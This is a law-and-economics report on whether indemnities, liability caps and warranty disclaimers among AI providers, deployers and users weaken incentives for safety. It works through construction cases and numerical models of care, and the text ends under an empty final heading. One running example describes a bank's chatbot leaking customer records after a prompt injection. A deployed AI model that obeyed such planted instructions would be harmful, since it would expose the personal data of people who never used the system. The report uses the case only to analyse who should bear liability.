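# Whether contractual indemnities across the AI supply chain weaken incentives for safety

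## What an indemnity does and who is in the AI supply chain

An indemnity is a promise by one firm to pay for losses or claims that fall on another. Indemnities are common in commercial contracts, and companies that build, resell and use AI systems now exchange them too, usually alongside caps on liability and disclaimers of warranty. Whether these clauses weaken the incentive to make AI systems safe is an open question. There is a precedent in construction, where powerful firms used indemnities to make subcontractors pay for accidents, even those caused by the powerful firms' own negligence. Most US states passed laws limiting the practice.

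Under a provider indemnity, a firm that develops an AI model or sells access to it (the provider) pays for certain claims made against a firm that builds the model into its own product or uses it in its own work (the deployer). This moves losses back towards whoever trained the model, so if it makes anyone careless, it is probably the deployer. Under a customer indemnity, the deployer or an individual user pays for certain claims made against the provider. This moves losses away from whoever trained the model, so the concern is that the provider will be careless. Companies use both kinds. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared the terms of nine AI coding tools and found that OpenAI offered to cover some claims against its enterprise customers, while Replit, Cursor and JetBrains required users to cover claims against the companies.

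### The clauses

The party that promises to pay is the indemnitor, and the party it protects is the indemnitee. California's Civil Code, which the Supreme Court of California quoted in *Crawford v. Weather Shield* (2008), allows an indemnitor to take on the legal consequences of its own conduct, the indemnitee's, or another person's. Most of the trouble comes from indemnities that cover the indemnitee's own mistakes.

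An indemnity does not affect the injured person's claim. In *Norman McMunn v. Hertz Equipment Rental Corporation*, a case that Posner (1986) decided, a construction worker was hurt on a small loader that his employer, Eichleay, had leased from Hertz. The worker sued Hertz for missing a defect when it inspected the machine. Eichleay had promised in the lease to cover Hertz against such suits, and the court upheld the promise, but the worker's suit against Hertz still went ahead. An indemnity settles which of the two firms finally pays, and if the indemnitor is judgment-proof (too poor or too thinly insured to pay), the indemnitee still owes the victim the full amount. The concern about indemnities is therefore mostly about what happens before the accident, when a firm that expects someone else to pay is deciding how careful to be.

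Contracts often add a duty to defend, a promise to run the other party's legal defence or pay for it. This duty starts earlier than the indemnity and can cost money even if no indemnity is ever owed. In *Crawford*, homeowners in a California housing project sued the developer over leaking windows and other defects. A jury found that the window supplier, Weather Shield, had not been negligent, so it owed no indemnity under the contract as the parties read it. Weather Shield still had to pay $131,274 towards the developer's lawyers, because the Supreme Court of California held that a duty to defend takes effect as soon as someone makes the claim. For a firm facing suits over unsettled law, as AI firms do over copyright, this duty may be worth as much as the indemnity.

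Liability caps and warranty disclaimers mainly govern what the two contracting parties can claim from each other. A liability cap limits the total that one can owe the other. Anthropic's consumer terms, for example, set it at $100 or the amount the user paid, whichever is greater. A warranty is a promise about a product's quality. A seller who supplies the product "as is" withdraws that promise, so a buyer who receives faulty output cannot sue for breach of it. Neither clause ordinarily binds people outside the contract. A pedestrian hit by a delivery robot can sue its maker for the full injury, whatever the robot's buyer agreed to. But if a cap also applies to an indemnity, a provider that promises to cover every claim has to pay only up to the cap.

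Insurance is the most common indemnity, as Posner (2011) remarked in *Wilder Corporation of Delaware v. Thompson Drainage and Levee District*. An insurer collects premiums from many policyholders and spreads losses across them. A subcontractor or software start-up that gives an indemnity has no such pool, but it may be able to prevent the accident, which an insurer seldom can. California courts construe an unclear insurance policy against the insurer, who usually drafted it. For other indemnities, they require especially clear wording before a firm can be indemnified for its own active negligence, because that firm often has the bargaining power. Large construction firms tend to want both insurance and other indemnities because a claim may exceed the policy's limit or fall outside its coverage, as Stewart (2024) notes in *A New Alabama Construction Indemnity Regime*.

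### Three forms, one accident

Construction lawyers sort indemnities by how closely the payment follows fault. Suppose a construction accident causes a $1,000,000 injury, and a jury puts 70% of the fault on the general contractor and 30% on a subcontractor. Under joint and several liability, the victim may collect the whole sum from either firm, even from one that was only 1% at fault. Suppose the victim collects from the general contractor, which then seeks reimbursement from the subcontractor under their indemnity clause.

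With a broad-form indemnity, the subcontractor pays the whole loss, even if the general contractor alone was at fault. With an intermediate-form indemnity, the subcontractor pays the whole loss unless the general contractor alone was at fault. With a limited-form indemnity, the subcontractor pays only the share that matches its own fault. These are the amounts that the subcontractor owes as the jury's finding changes:

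| Fault: general contractor / subcontractor | Broad form | Intermediate form | Limited form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 30% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $300,000 |
| 99% / 1% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |
| 100% / 0% | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |

Gaille and Harris (2023), in *Control, Fault, and Knock-for-Knock*, point out that under the intermediate form (the middle column), a contractor who is even 1% responsible owes everything, so in this example a single percentage point of fault can cost a million dollars. Defenders of this form reply that the subcontractor's conduct was at least a necessary cause of the accident. They also like that it is cheaper, because once the general contractor has established some fault on the subcontractor's part, nobody needs to litigate the exact shares. The limited form leaves each firm with the cost of its own fault, but somebody has to prove what that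 fault was, and Stewart expects general contractors to build the cost of those disputes into their prices.

The intermediate form is harder to apply when a third firm is involved. Suppose the general contractor is 60% at fault, the crane's manufacturer 40%, and the subcontractor not at all. Stewart describes the intermediate form as requiring some fault by the subcontractor, so the subcontractor would owe nothing here. But the usual wording, including Stewart's own sample clause, makes an exception only for the indemnitee's *sole* negligence, and the general contractor was not solely negligent. Taken literally, the clause requires a blameless subcontractor to reimburse everything the general contractor paid. This matters little on a job with two firms, but it matters more for AI, where half a dozen firms may have contributed to the same failure.

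(Where many contractors share a site and fault is expensive to untangle, energy companies often give up on fault entirely. Under a "knock-for-knock" indemnity each party bears its own losses, whoever caused them.)

### Who is in the AI supply chain

"Chain" is a slightly misleading word. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to trace relationships among about 9,700 organisations, and describes the result as a network. Firms hold several roles at once. OpenAI does research, sells models to other companies and runs its own chatbot, and some cloud companies both rent out computers and train models. A firm can therefore give an indemnity in one contract and receive one in another.

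Still, most AI products pass through a recognisable series of parties, each of which controls something different. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from an industry project called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes a customer-service chatbot that leaks personal records after a prompt injection, an attack that disguises instructions to the model as ordinary text. Suppose the chatbot belongs to a bank.

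Data suppliers collect or label the material that the model provider trains on, and only they can record where each item came from when they obtain it. The model provider can train the model to resist planted instructions, which nobody further along the chain can do as long as the provider keeps the model's internal parameters private. A cloud company may then resell access to the model and run it on its own machines. Its particular job is to isolate each customer's processes, so that a break-in at the bank doesn't spread to other customers. An application builder writes the software around the model and can design it so that the chatbot cannot fetch personal records.

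The bank is next in the chain, and it decides which of its databases the chatbot may reach. The builder and the bank both count as deployers because each puts the provider's model to work, though the builder controls the code and the bank controls the records. The end user controls what goes into the conversation and what happens to the answer. For example, a customer can decline to type in a card number, and a bank clerk can check a reply before acting on it. The last party is the person whose records leak, who may never have used the chatbot. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls this person the recipient, someone who experiences the AI's action but had no part in producing it. Recipients can rarely do anything beforehand, but they can limit the damage afterwards, for example by changing a password.

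How responsibility is divided depends on the product. In its customer guidance, Microsoft divides AI systems into platform, application and usage layers, and explains that a customer who buys finished software takes on less of the protective work than one who builds on Microsoft's platform or trains a custom model. Knowledge is also divided among the parties. Reed and colleagues observe that model developers know how their models fail but not how people will use them. The firms that adapt a model are often smaller and less technically capable, but they adapt it in the settings where harm occurs. Users understand their own purposes best but may never hear about flaws that someone upstream has already found.

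Some precautions are better taken once, by the model's provider. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, give the example of stopping a model from reproducing sensitive training data, which a provider can do more reliably than many downstream developers each adding their own filter. But they also argue that a provider cannot foresee every risk that arises once someone connects the model to particular tools in a particular workplace. That rules out the simplest answer, which is to make the provider bear every loss.

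CoSAI wants exactly one accountable party for each component, partly because firms otherwise tend to blame one another. The model provider blames the configuration, the cloud company points to its customer, and the application team cites the limits of the model. An indemnity can undo this assignment of accountability by making one firm pay when another should have acted. Gardhouse and colleagues note that US software providers have sometimes shifted the management of risk onto end users, which can undermine safety when the party responsible for a risk lacks practical control over it.

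Indemnities can also work the other way, passing a loss back through a series of contracts to someone who could have prevented it. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025), a paper on copyright, proposes that the model provider should pay for infringement when the copied work appears too often in the training data, and suggests that the provider could perhaps pass the bill on to the data supplier. But each contract covers only what its parties wrote into it. Forrest and Gressel warn in *Indemnification Issues in the AI Space*, a podcast for the law firm Paul, Weiss, that a company using one model layered on top of another may find that its protection extends to only one of them. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) explains that parties may divide liability between themselves, but the facts and the EU's AI Act determine who counts as a provider or a deployer for regulatory purposes.

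Two terms from law and economics help in judging these arrangements. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. The least-cost avoider is the party that can prevent a given harm at the lowest cost, and much of accident law tries to place the loss on that party.

Posner saw both in the loader case. Hertz did not know how Eichleay would use the machine, so the indemnity may well have put the cost on the firm better placed to prevent the accident. Yet a general contractor who can shift liability to others may do less to keep a site safe, even if it pays for this through a higher contract price. With the bank's chatbot, the least-cost avoider depends on what went wrong. It is probably the provider if the model obeyed a planted instruction that better training would have taught it to ignore, and it is the bank if the bank connected a database that the chatbot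 never needed. A customer indemnity covering every claim would make the bank bear the loss in both cases, although the provider should bear it if it skimped on training.

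## Economic theory: when shifting a loss changes how much care is taken

Economists who study accidents start by adding up the costs. Suppose a provider spends x dollars on care, a deployer spends y, and an accident would do L dollars of harm to somebody outside their contract. The chance of an accident, p(x, y), falls as either firm spends more. The expected cost to society is

x + y + p(x, y)L

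and the aim is to make that sum as small as possible. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, surveys the theory that grew out of this expression, which economists have lately extended to AI markets. Shavell's two parties are an injurer and a victim, but the same arithmetic works for two firms that could each prevent harm to a third person.

At the minimum, the last dollar that each firm spends on care reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar:

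−(∂p/∂x)L = 1 and −(∂p/∂y)L = 1

Here ∂p/∂x is the change in the probability of an accident for each extra dollar the provider spends. It is negative because care makes accidents less likely, hence the minus sign. If a firm stops spending before this point, it misses chances to prevent more than a dollar of harm for a dollar, and if it continues past this point, it spends more than a dollar to prevent each further dollar of harm.

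Suppose the provider expects to end up paying a share s of any loss. It minimises its own bill, x + s·p(x, y)L, so it stops spending on care when −(∂p/∂x)sL = 1. If s is 1, it spends the right amount. If s is one half, it stops when another dollar of care would still prevent two dollars of harm. If s is zero, it spends nothing. An indemnity affects safety by changing s. It also moves the deployer's share, 1 − s, in the opposite direction, so a clause that makes one firm more careful tends to make the other less careful. In the extreme case Shavell describes, a victim who is certain of full compensation has no financial reason to take care.

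### A worked example

Many precautions are all or nothing. Suppose an AI product has a 10% chance of causing a $1,000,000 loss. The provider can test the model for $20,000, which cuts the chance by 6 percentage points. The deployer can pay staff $15,000 to review the model's output, which cuts the chance by 2 percentage points.

| Who takes care | Spending on care | Chance of accident | Expected loss | Expected total cost |
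|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | 10% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Deployer only | $15,000 | 8% | $80,000 | $95,000 |
| Provider only | $20,000 | 4% | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| Both | $35,000 | 2% | $20,000 | $55,000 |

The total cost to society is lowest if the provider tests and the deployer reviews. If the provider bears the whole loss, it tests, because testing reduces the loss by $60,000. The deployer bears none of the loss, so it skips the review, and the total cost is $60,000. If a customer indemnity shifts the whole loss to the deployer, the deployer reviews, because spending $15,000 on review reduces the loss by $20,000. But the provider no longer tests, and the total cost rises to $95,000.

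No percentage split of the $1,000,000 loss gets both firms to act. The provider tests only if it bears more than $333,333, because 6% of that amount equals the cost of the test. The deployer reviews only if it bears more than $750,000. Those two amounts add up to more than the whole loss. To reach $55,000, the payment has to depend on what each firm did.

A negligence rule can give both the provider and the deployer a reason to take care. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for any accident it causes, however careful it was, whereas under a negligence rule it owes nothing if it met the court's standard of due care. Suppose due care requires the provider to test and the deployer to review, and a firm that alone falls short pays the whole loss. If the provider tests, a deployer that skips its review saves $15,000 but faces an expected bill of $40,000. If the deployer reviews, a provider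 that skips its test saves $20,000 but faces an expected bill of $80,000. Shavell credits Brown (1973) with the general result that all the usual versions of the negligence rule lead both parties to the best level of care, provided the courts set the standard correctly.

A limited-form indemnity preserves this result because each firm still pays for its own fault. A broad-form indemnity destroys it because the deployer pays even when only the provider was careless. The intermediate form preserves it better than its reputation suggests. If the deployer reviews properly, a provider that skipped its test is solely at fault and has to pay. But this works only if a careful deployer can count on being found free of fault. If a jury can nearly always assign it 1% of the fault, the intermediate form has the same effect as the broad one.

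Proving fault is also a problem. Shavell notes that a court cannot enforce care it cannot see, such as how often a driver checks the mirror. A court probably cannot see how seriously a provider's engineers took a worrying test result either. For energy projects, Gaille and Harris suggest moving the burden of proof, so that the contractor who controls the site must prove that the owner caused the loss. They draw on an English case of 1863 in which a barrel of flour fell from a shop window onto a passer-by, who had no way of finding out why. The court presumed that the shopkeeper, who controlled the barrels, was negligent. The equivalent for AI would be to make the provider prove the deployer's mistake when the failure began inside a model that only the provider can inspect.

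Even under a perfect negligence rule, victims bear an expected loss of $20,000 when both firms are careful. The firms spend $35,000 between them, so they will launch any product worth more than that to them, although its true cost is $55,000. Shavell calls this the problem of activity levels. Legal systems have usually put the remaining loss entirely on the injurer or entirely on the victim, and *Sharing Residual Liability* considers splitting it. If the law puts it on the firms, an indemnity that covers only accidents where both were careful should not reduce care, because neither firm can trigger it by being careless.

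### The least-cost avoider

Courts and negotiators seldom know enough to work out the right level of care for everyone. In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi popularised a shortcut: put the loss on the least-cost avoider, the party that could prevent the accident at the lowest cost. Shavell points out that this assumes either party could prevent the accident alone with a single fixed precaution. If so, once one party takes that precaution, any care by the other is wasted.

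That isn't true in the example, since both precautions are worth buying, but the shortcut still does fairly well. Each dollar of testing prevents $3 of expected loss, and each dollar of review prevents $1.33. A full provider indemnity, which puts the whole loss on the provider, costs society $5,000 more than the best outcome, while a full customer indemnity, which puts it on the deployer, costs $40,000 more. The ranking could easily reverse for the bank with the unneeded database, because disconnecting the database is cheap and the provider's testing may hardly help.

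Whether both parties should take care depends largely on how their precautions interact. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) distinguishes joint care, where each party's effort makes the other's more productive, from alternative care, where it makes the other's less productive. Suppose the provider's testing already catches most of what the deployer's reviewers would have found, so that review lowers the risk of loss by only half a percentage point. Review then saves $5,000 in expected losses but costs $15,000, so only the provider should act.

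Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa are mainly concerned with parties who don't know each other's costs, such as the crews of two barges about to collide. Neither crew can predict whom a court will hold responsible, and each crew's care reduces the other's expected bill. Both are therefore tempted to leave precautions to the other, and together they take too little care. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa prefer fines, which a careless party owes whether or not an accident follows. Their analysis assumes that the parties cannot make an agreement beforehand, but a provider and a deployer can. This favours indemnities, since even a crude clause settles in advance who will pay.

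The clause may still name the wrong firm, and courts often hold the parties to it. In the Wilder case, a company sold 6,600 acres of Illinois farmland to The Nature Conservancy and guaranteed that the land was free of petroleum, but it was contaminated. Wilder blamed the local drainage district, which stored fuel there for its pumps. Posner agreed that the district was probably the only party that could have prevented the contamination, but Wilder still lost because it had chosen to take the risk. In Posner's view, it would have received a higher price for the land for doing so. Wilder could also have bargained for a subrogation clause, which would have let it take over the buyer's claim against the district, but it did not.

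### Bargaining around a bad clause

If firms can bargain, which of them is initially liable for a loss may have little effect on how much care they take. *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) makes this argument with the example of cattle that stray onto a neighbour's crops. Suppose adding a third steer to the herd destroys an extra $3 of crops a year. If the rancher is liable, keeping that steer costs $3 in compensation. If the rancher isn't liable, the farmer will offer up to $3 to have the steer removed, and keeping it means turning that money down. Either way the third steer costs the rancher $3, so the herd ends up the same size and the law affects only how wealth is divided between the two.

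By the same reasoning, the firms can bargain around a bad indemnity. When the deployer bears the whole loss, testing is worth $60,000 to it and costs the provider $20,000. Any payment between those figures leaves both firms better off, and the total cost falls from $95,000 to $55,000. When the provider bears the whole loss, it can pay the deployer to review, but it would offer at most $20,000 and the deployer would accept no less than $15,000. If negotiating costs $10,000, the firms will agree on testing, which saves $40,000, but not on review, which saves only $5,000.

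Coase thought costless bargaining was very unrealistic. The parties have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and inspect the work afterwards. A provider and a deployer have already done most of this by the time they sign a contract, so they are better placed than strangers to reach a Coasean bargain. Inspection is still expensive, though, and one provider may have many customers. Suppose ten deployers each face a $100,000 loss instead of one facing $1,000,000. Testing is still worth $60,000 in total, but only $6,000 to each deployer. At least four would have to share the cost, and each would rather the others paid. Coase suggested direct regulation as an alternative for problems such as factory smoke, which may affect too many people for a single firm to bring them all under one management.

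In the loader case, Hertz rented out its loaders for building work, road work and clearing snow. Posner doubted that voiding its indemnity for building sites alone would make Hertz inspect the loaders more carefully if such sites were a small part of its business. A firm that takes one level of care for all its customers responds to its average exposure. If an AI provider tests a model once and sells it to thousands of firms, an indemnity negotiated with one of them will hardly affect the testing, but the provider's standard terms might.

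An indemnity should not change how much care firms take if the indemnitor can observe how much care the other firm takes and charge it more for taking less, if the indemnitor can pay, if victims can claim their full losses, and if both firms understand the bargain. Each of these conditions fails at least some of the time.

### Observing and pricing care

Defenders of indemnities often point out that the protected party pays for them. Gaille and Harris write that when an owner shifts more risk to a contractor, both should expect the price of the work to rise, and to rise less for losses that the contractor can prevent. The owner therefore has a reason not to shift every risk.

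In the example, a deployer that gives its customers a full indemnity will want a discount on the model. If it can verify that the provider has tested, the indemnity costs it $35,000, which is the review plus the remaining expected loss. If it can't, it should assume the provider hasn't tested and ask for $95,000. A $20,000 test that the deployer can verify therefore reduces the discount by $60,000, so the provider tests. If the deployer can't verify testing, the provider has to give the $95,000 discount either way, so it skips the test to save $20,000, even though it pays for its carelessness through the lower price. Posner compares this to liability insurance, which may make people more careless even if they end up paying for it in higher premiums.

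The provider is also worse off in the invisible case. Without the indemnity, it would have tested and borne a total cost of $60,000. A provider that still asks for the indemnity is probably paying too little for it, or wants it for another reason, such as avoiding arguments over fault.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyses how liability insurance affects care. Where insurers can observe care and tie premiums to it, a cautious injurer with enough assets buys full cover and takes the right amount of care. Where they can't, the injurer buys only partial cover, because a fully covered firm would take no care and the premium would reflect that. If the law then forces everyone to buy full cover from insurers who cannot observe care, injurers take none. A full indemnity from a customer who cannot observe the provider's care creates the same incentives. Shavell's examples suggest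 that some kinds of care are easier to observe than others. An insurer can easily check whether a power company has installed a safety device, but it may not be able to tell how well the company trains the operators of its nuclear plant.

In an intermediate case, the other side can see how much care is taken, but nobody can write that care into an enforceable contract. Chakravarty and MacLeod (2008), in *Contracting in the Shadow of the Law*, study this case using the standard contracts of the American Institute of Architects. Builders can judge how much work the buyer has put into a design and bid accordingly, so a buyer who skimps on planning pays more. Their model concerns design and cost rather than accidents, but it suggests that testing could affect the price of an AI model even if the contract doesn't mention it, as long as customers can judge the testing before they sign. Care taken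 after signing, such as fixing a newly discovered flaw, would need some other incentive.

### The indemnitor as monitor

A firm that will have to pay for someone else's mistakes has a reason to prevent them. The law relies on this in employment. When an employee negligently injures someone at work, the employer is liable even if it did nothing wrong. It could in principle recover the money from the employee, but employees often can't pay. The employer therefore expects to bear the loss, which, as Posner explains in the Wilder opinion, gives it a reason to screen applicants and supervise employees more carefully. On this view, a customer indemnity might lead deployers to supervise their providers.

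The employment case works because the party that pays also controls the work. Similarly, Shavell finds that extending liability beyond the injurer reduces risk to the extent that the additional party has assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. A general contractor can order a subcontractor to put up a guardrail, but a subcontractor that has indemnified the general contractor usually can't give it orders. A small company that buys access to an AI model usually can't give the provider orders either, though it can ask for test results or buy elsewhere.

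It also needs enough at stake. A deployer that can pay the full $1,000,000 would spend up to $40,000 on checking, since testing is worth $60,000 to it and costs $20,000. A deployer with assets of $300,000 gains only $18,000 from the test. That doesn't even cover the test, so it won't pay anybody to check. (An insurer, which covers many firms and can compare them, may be a better monitor than any one customer.)

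A different defence is that no indemnity can shift every cost of an accident. Johnson, in *Collapsing the Legal Impediments to Indemnification*, a 1994 article on construction, lists the costs that stay with a general contractor: lower morale on the site, production time lost while new workers learn the job, and the trouble of litigation. Federal safety law and unions add to the pressure to prevent accidents. Johnson also treats the subcontractor as the general contractor's insurer, and argues that if indemnities made contractors less careful, compulsory car insurance should likewise cause a wave of accidents.

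In the example, a fully indemnified provider still tests if an accident would cost it more than $333,333 in losses the indemnity does not cover, such as lost customers. A scandal could easily cost a large AI company that much, but a leak that nobody traces to its model would not. The car comparison is weaker than it looks because an insured driver, unlike a model provider, still risks being hurt in the crash.

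### Whether the indemnitor can pay

Shavell's 1986 paper analyses injurers who cannot pay for all the harm they cause. A firm with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000, because that is all it can lose. A risk-neutral firm whose assets, A, are less than the loss chooses a level of care x, valued in dollars, to minimise x + p(x)A, where p(x) is the probability of the loss. It stops adding care when −p′(x)A = 1, the point at which another dollar of care reduces its expected payment by one dollar. Under strict liability, a very poor firm takes no care, and above some level of wealth, care rises with assets. Negligence produces more care in Shavell's model, because a firm can escape liability by meeting the standard, which may be worth doing even when its assets fall short of the loss. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a reply to Shavell, shows that this ranking depends on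 treating care as effort. If care costs money, strict liability produces more care than negligence.

A firm with few assets also has little reason to buy insurance. If it has $30,000 and buys $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses that it would otherwise not have had to pay. Customers that give large indemnities and have few assets may therefore have no insurance to cover them either.

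This sounds like an argument for insisting on wealthy indemnitors, but the example gives a stranger answer. Suppose the victim can sue the provider, and the provider then claims on its customer indemnity:

| Deployer's assets | Loss the provider still bears | Loss the deployer bears | Who takes care | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $700,000 | $300,000 | Provider | $60,000 |
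| $700,000 | $300,000 | $700,000 | Nobody | $100,000 |
| $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | Deployer | $95,000 |

With a deployer that has only $300,000, the provider still faces $700,000, so testing saves it $42,000 and it tests. The indemnity does little damage because the deployer can't pay most of it. The middle row is the worst because each firm's share is slightly too small to justify the cost of its precaution. So if the firms cannot bargain, a solvent indemnitor isn't necessarily good for safety. Solvency helps when the indemnitor is the firm better placed to take care, or when it can use its money to get the other firm to take care.

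This result requires that the victim can collect the full amount from the provider, which joint and several liability allows. *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* explains that this rule generally makes a victim's claim worth more than a rule limiting each defendant to its own share would, which affects how careful defendants are beforehand.

### Whether victims can claim

Suppose instead that the victim can sue only the deployer, perhaps because the law treats the deployer as the seller of the product. The deployer can recover part of its loss from the provider, but a liability cap limits that recovery to $50,000. Testing now saves the provider only 6% of $50,000, or $3,000, so it does not test. The deployer bears the other $950,000 and reviews, so the total is $95,000, the same as under a full customer indemnity. A liability cap can therefore be as harmful as an indemnity,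 though it looks more modest. In this example, the provider would test only if the cap were above $333,333.

If the deployer is also poor, bargaining cannot help. Suppose the deployer has $300,000 and the provider owes it nothing. Together the two firms stand to lose $300,000, so testing would save them $18,000 but cost $20,000. They would not agree to test even if they understood each other perfectly and could negotiate for free, because most of the loss falls on someone outside the negotiation.

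Some injurers never end up in court. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan discuss this "disappearing defendant" problem alongside the judgment-proof one in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*. It seems likely to matter for AI, since a person whose records leak may never learn which company's system leaked them. If only one victim in three collects, a provider that bears the whole legal bill saves just $20,000 by testing, which is what the test costs. If fewer collect, the provider won't test whatever its contracts contain, so the indemnity isn't the cause.

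Posner's argument in *McMunn v. Hertz* depends on whether victims are fully compensated. If they always were, he reasons, the additional carelessness that an indemnity causes would not matter. Victims would be no worse off, and the two firms would be better off, or they would not have signed. But compensation is often incomplete, and then the carelessness may leave victims worse off. In construction, an injured worker's usual remedy is workers' compensation, which pays less than a successful lawsuit, although it is easier to obtain.

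Incomplete compensation also weakens the other safeguards. Suppose victims recover only half their losses and a customer indemnity puts the whole legal bill on the deployer. Review now costs the deployer $15,000 but saves it only $10,000, so neither firm takes care, and together they expect to pay $50,000. Under their best bargain, the provider would test, cutting their joint bill to $40,000. Correcting the clause therefore gains them $10,000, compared with $40,000 when compensation is complete. If negotiating and checking cost $12,000, they will leave the clause alone, and the expected cost to society will stay at $100,000.

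Posner notes that construction workers can also protect themselves by demanding higher wages for dangerous jobs. There is good evidence that workers do get higher wages for such jobs, though perhaps not high enough, since they may not know about the danger. A bank customer whose records leak earns no wage that could rise to compensate for the risk, and may not even know that the bank uses an AI model.

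### Informed bargaining

An indemnitor that underestimates the risk will charge too little for its promise. Suppose the deployer believes that the chance of an accident is 1% when it is really 10%, and that testing would cut it to 0.4%. It will value the test at $6,000, so it won't pay the provider $20,000 to run it. It will also ask for far too small a discount in return for its indemnity, so the provider avoids both the loss and most of the price of shifting it.

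Courts have tried to make sure that indemnitors at least know what they are signing. In *NES Rentals Holdings v. Steine Cold Storage*, a subcontractor had rented a boom lift under an agreement that included an indemnity. Indiana's courts call paying for another firm's negligence a "harsh burden" and assume that nobody would accept it lightly. A federal appeals court held that the rental company could not enforce the indemnity because the clause did not clearly state that the subcontractor was accepting that burden. Under a rule like this, an indemnitor can see from the contract that it will have to pay for an accident, but still can't see how likely the accident is.

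Johnson regards construction as relatively free of unequal bargaining power, because the parties usually have lawyers and deal with each other repeatedly. They can also inspect the site for hazards such as an unguarded hole. AI customers are often worse placed, because of the gap in knowledge that Reed and colleagues described. Under a customer indemnity, the customer has to put a price on the model's flaws, even though it knows less about them than the provider does. A provider indemnity shifts that task to the provider, which still has to guess what its customers will do with the model.

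## Formal models of safety spending by AI providers and deployers

This report has so far assumed that each firm has one precaution, which it either takes or doesn't. In several recent models of AI markets, firms choose how much to spend on safety, and the price of the AI model adjusts to their choices. These market models give different results on whether products are less safe when the provider bears no losses. Much of the difference depends on whether deployers can and will do the provider's safety work themselves.

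### One provider and several competing deployers

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots may give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Tsoy assumes that only the agencies bear the cost of such accidents, through lost reputation or fines, because a provider doesn't fully control how its customers train and deploy the model. Costs would fall in roughly the same way if every customer had agreed to indemnify the provider in full.

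The provider moves first and decides how much safety data to collect and train on. Each agency then negotiates a fee with the provider, decides how much safety data of its own to add, and finally decides how much to sell. An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the number of training examples the provider collects and k is the number the agency adds. The cost a would remain even with perfect training, and b measures how much accidents add to it when there is little safety data. The exponent β sets how quickly accidents fall as data accumulate. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 and discounts the provider's examples because they are less relevant to any one agency's business. Tsoy takes this form from scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors tend to fall as a power of the amount of training data.

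An agency adds examples until one more would cost as much as it saves. If each costs λ, the agency adds

k = max(0, T − n^ρ), where T = (βAb/λ)^(1/(1+β))

and A measures how strongly its profit responds to its costs. T is the agency's target for total safety data, and it does not depend on what the provider has done.

Suppose β is 1 and ρ is one half, so the provider's examples count as their square root. Suppose also that accidents would cost each agency $1,000,000 in profit if it had one example's worth of safety data, and that its own examples cost $100 each. Each agency then aims for a total worth 100 examples, which reduces its accident costs to $10,000. If the provider collects 625 examples, they are worth 25 to each agency, and each agency adds 75. If the provider does nothing beyond the model's baseline safety, which counts as one example, each agency adds 99. The total is 100 in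 both cases, so more work by the provider saves the agencies money but makes their products safer only if the provider's examples alone are worth more than 100, at which point the agencies add none.

In this model, a provider that neglects safety needn't make the final product less safe, because its customers compensate. But Tsoy gets this result by adding k and n^ρ, which assumes that enough work by an agency can replace any amount of work by the provider. That is plausible for teaching a chatbot not to give legal advice about bookings, but much less so for prompt injection, since the bank in the earlier example can't retrain a model whose parameters the provider keeps private.

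### Why the provider spends anything

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a liability rule that leaves any party without exposure gives that party an incentive to underinvest in safety. In Tsoy's model, the provider has no liability exposure but may still spend on safety, because agencies will pay more for a safer AI model. The provider and each agency split the gain from doing business together, and the provider's share, φ, reflects its bargaining power.

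Suppose there are ten agencies, the provider's share is one half, and its examples cost $10 each. The provider collects 625. If it collected 2,500, its examples would be worth 50 to each agency instead of 25, which would save the ten agencies $25,000 altogether. The extra examples would cost only $18,750, but the provider would receive half of the saving, or $12,500, so it stops at 625. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem. The agencies would jointly be willing to pay for the extra examples, but each negotiates its fee separately, after the provider has decided what to spend.

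With these numbers, the provider's underinvestment wastes $6,250 but does not affect accidents. It would affect them if the agencies could not do the missing work themselves.

A provider with enough bargaining power to take the whole gain would collect all 2,500 examples. The market power that lets a provider impose a customer indemnity may therefore also give it more of the return on its own safety work. Having many customers also helps, because the provider earns something from each of them through the fee. With forty agencies instead of ten, and the same stake for each, the provider would collect 10,000 examples and the agencies would add none. In the earlier Coasean example, by contrast, splitting one large deployer into ten small ones made it harder to get anyone to pay for testing.

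All of this depends on customers seeing how much safety work the provider has done before they agree on a price.

### Competition between deployers

Competition gives agencies a further reason to spend. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, so it gains mostly at their expense. Suppose the trips sold by the ten agencies are halfway between unrelated and identical on Tsoy's scale. A reduction in accident costs is then worth four times as much to the agency that achieves it as to the industry. The agencies aim for 100 examples each, although 50 would maximise the industry's profit.

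This is too much safety only from the firms' point of view. Tsoy's main measure of welfare adds what consumers gain from buying the product, but it doesn't subtract the harm they suffer in accidents. An appendix does subtract it, and the best level of spending then usually rises. The exception is when most of the harm comes from accidents that no amount of data would prevent. Safer products are cheaper to supply, so firms sell more of them, and the unpreventable accidents multiply. (This is Shavell's problem of activity levels again.)

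Competition can also reduce safety spending. As more agencies enter, each sells less and has less profit to lose from accidents, so its target falls. The provider also has less to gain from a better model when it charges by the token (the amount of text the model processes) rather than by subscription. Token fees raise the cost of every sale, so a dollar of fees reduces an agency's profit by more than a dollar. In the example, the provider would collect about 410 examples under token fees, compared with 625 under a subscription.

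### Making the provider liable

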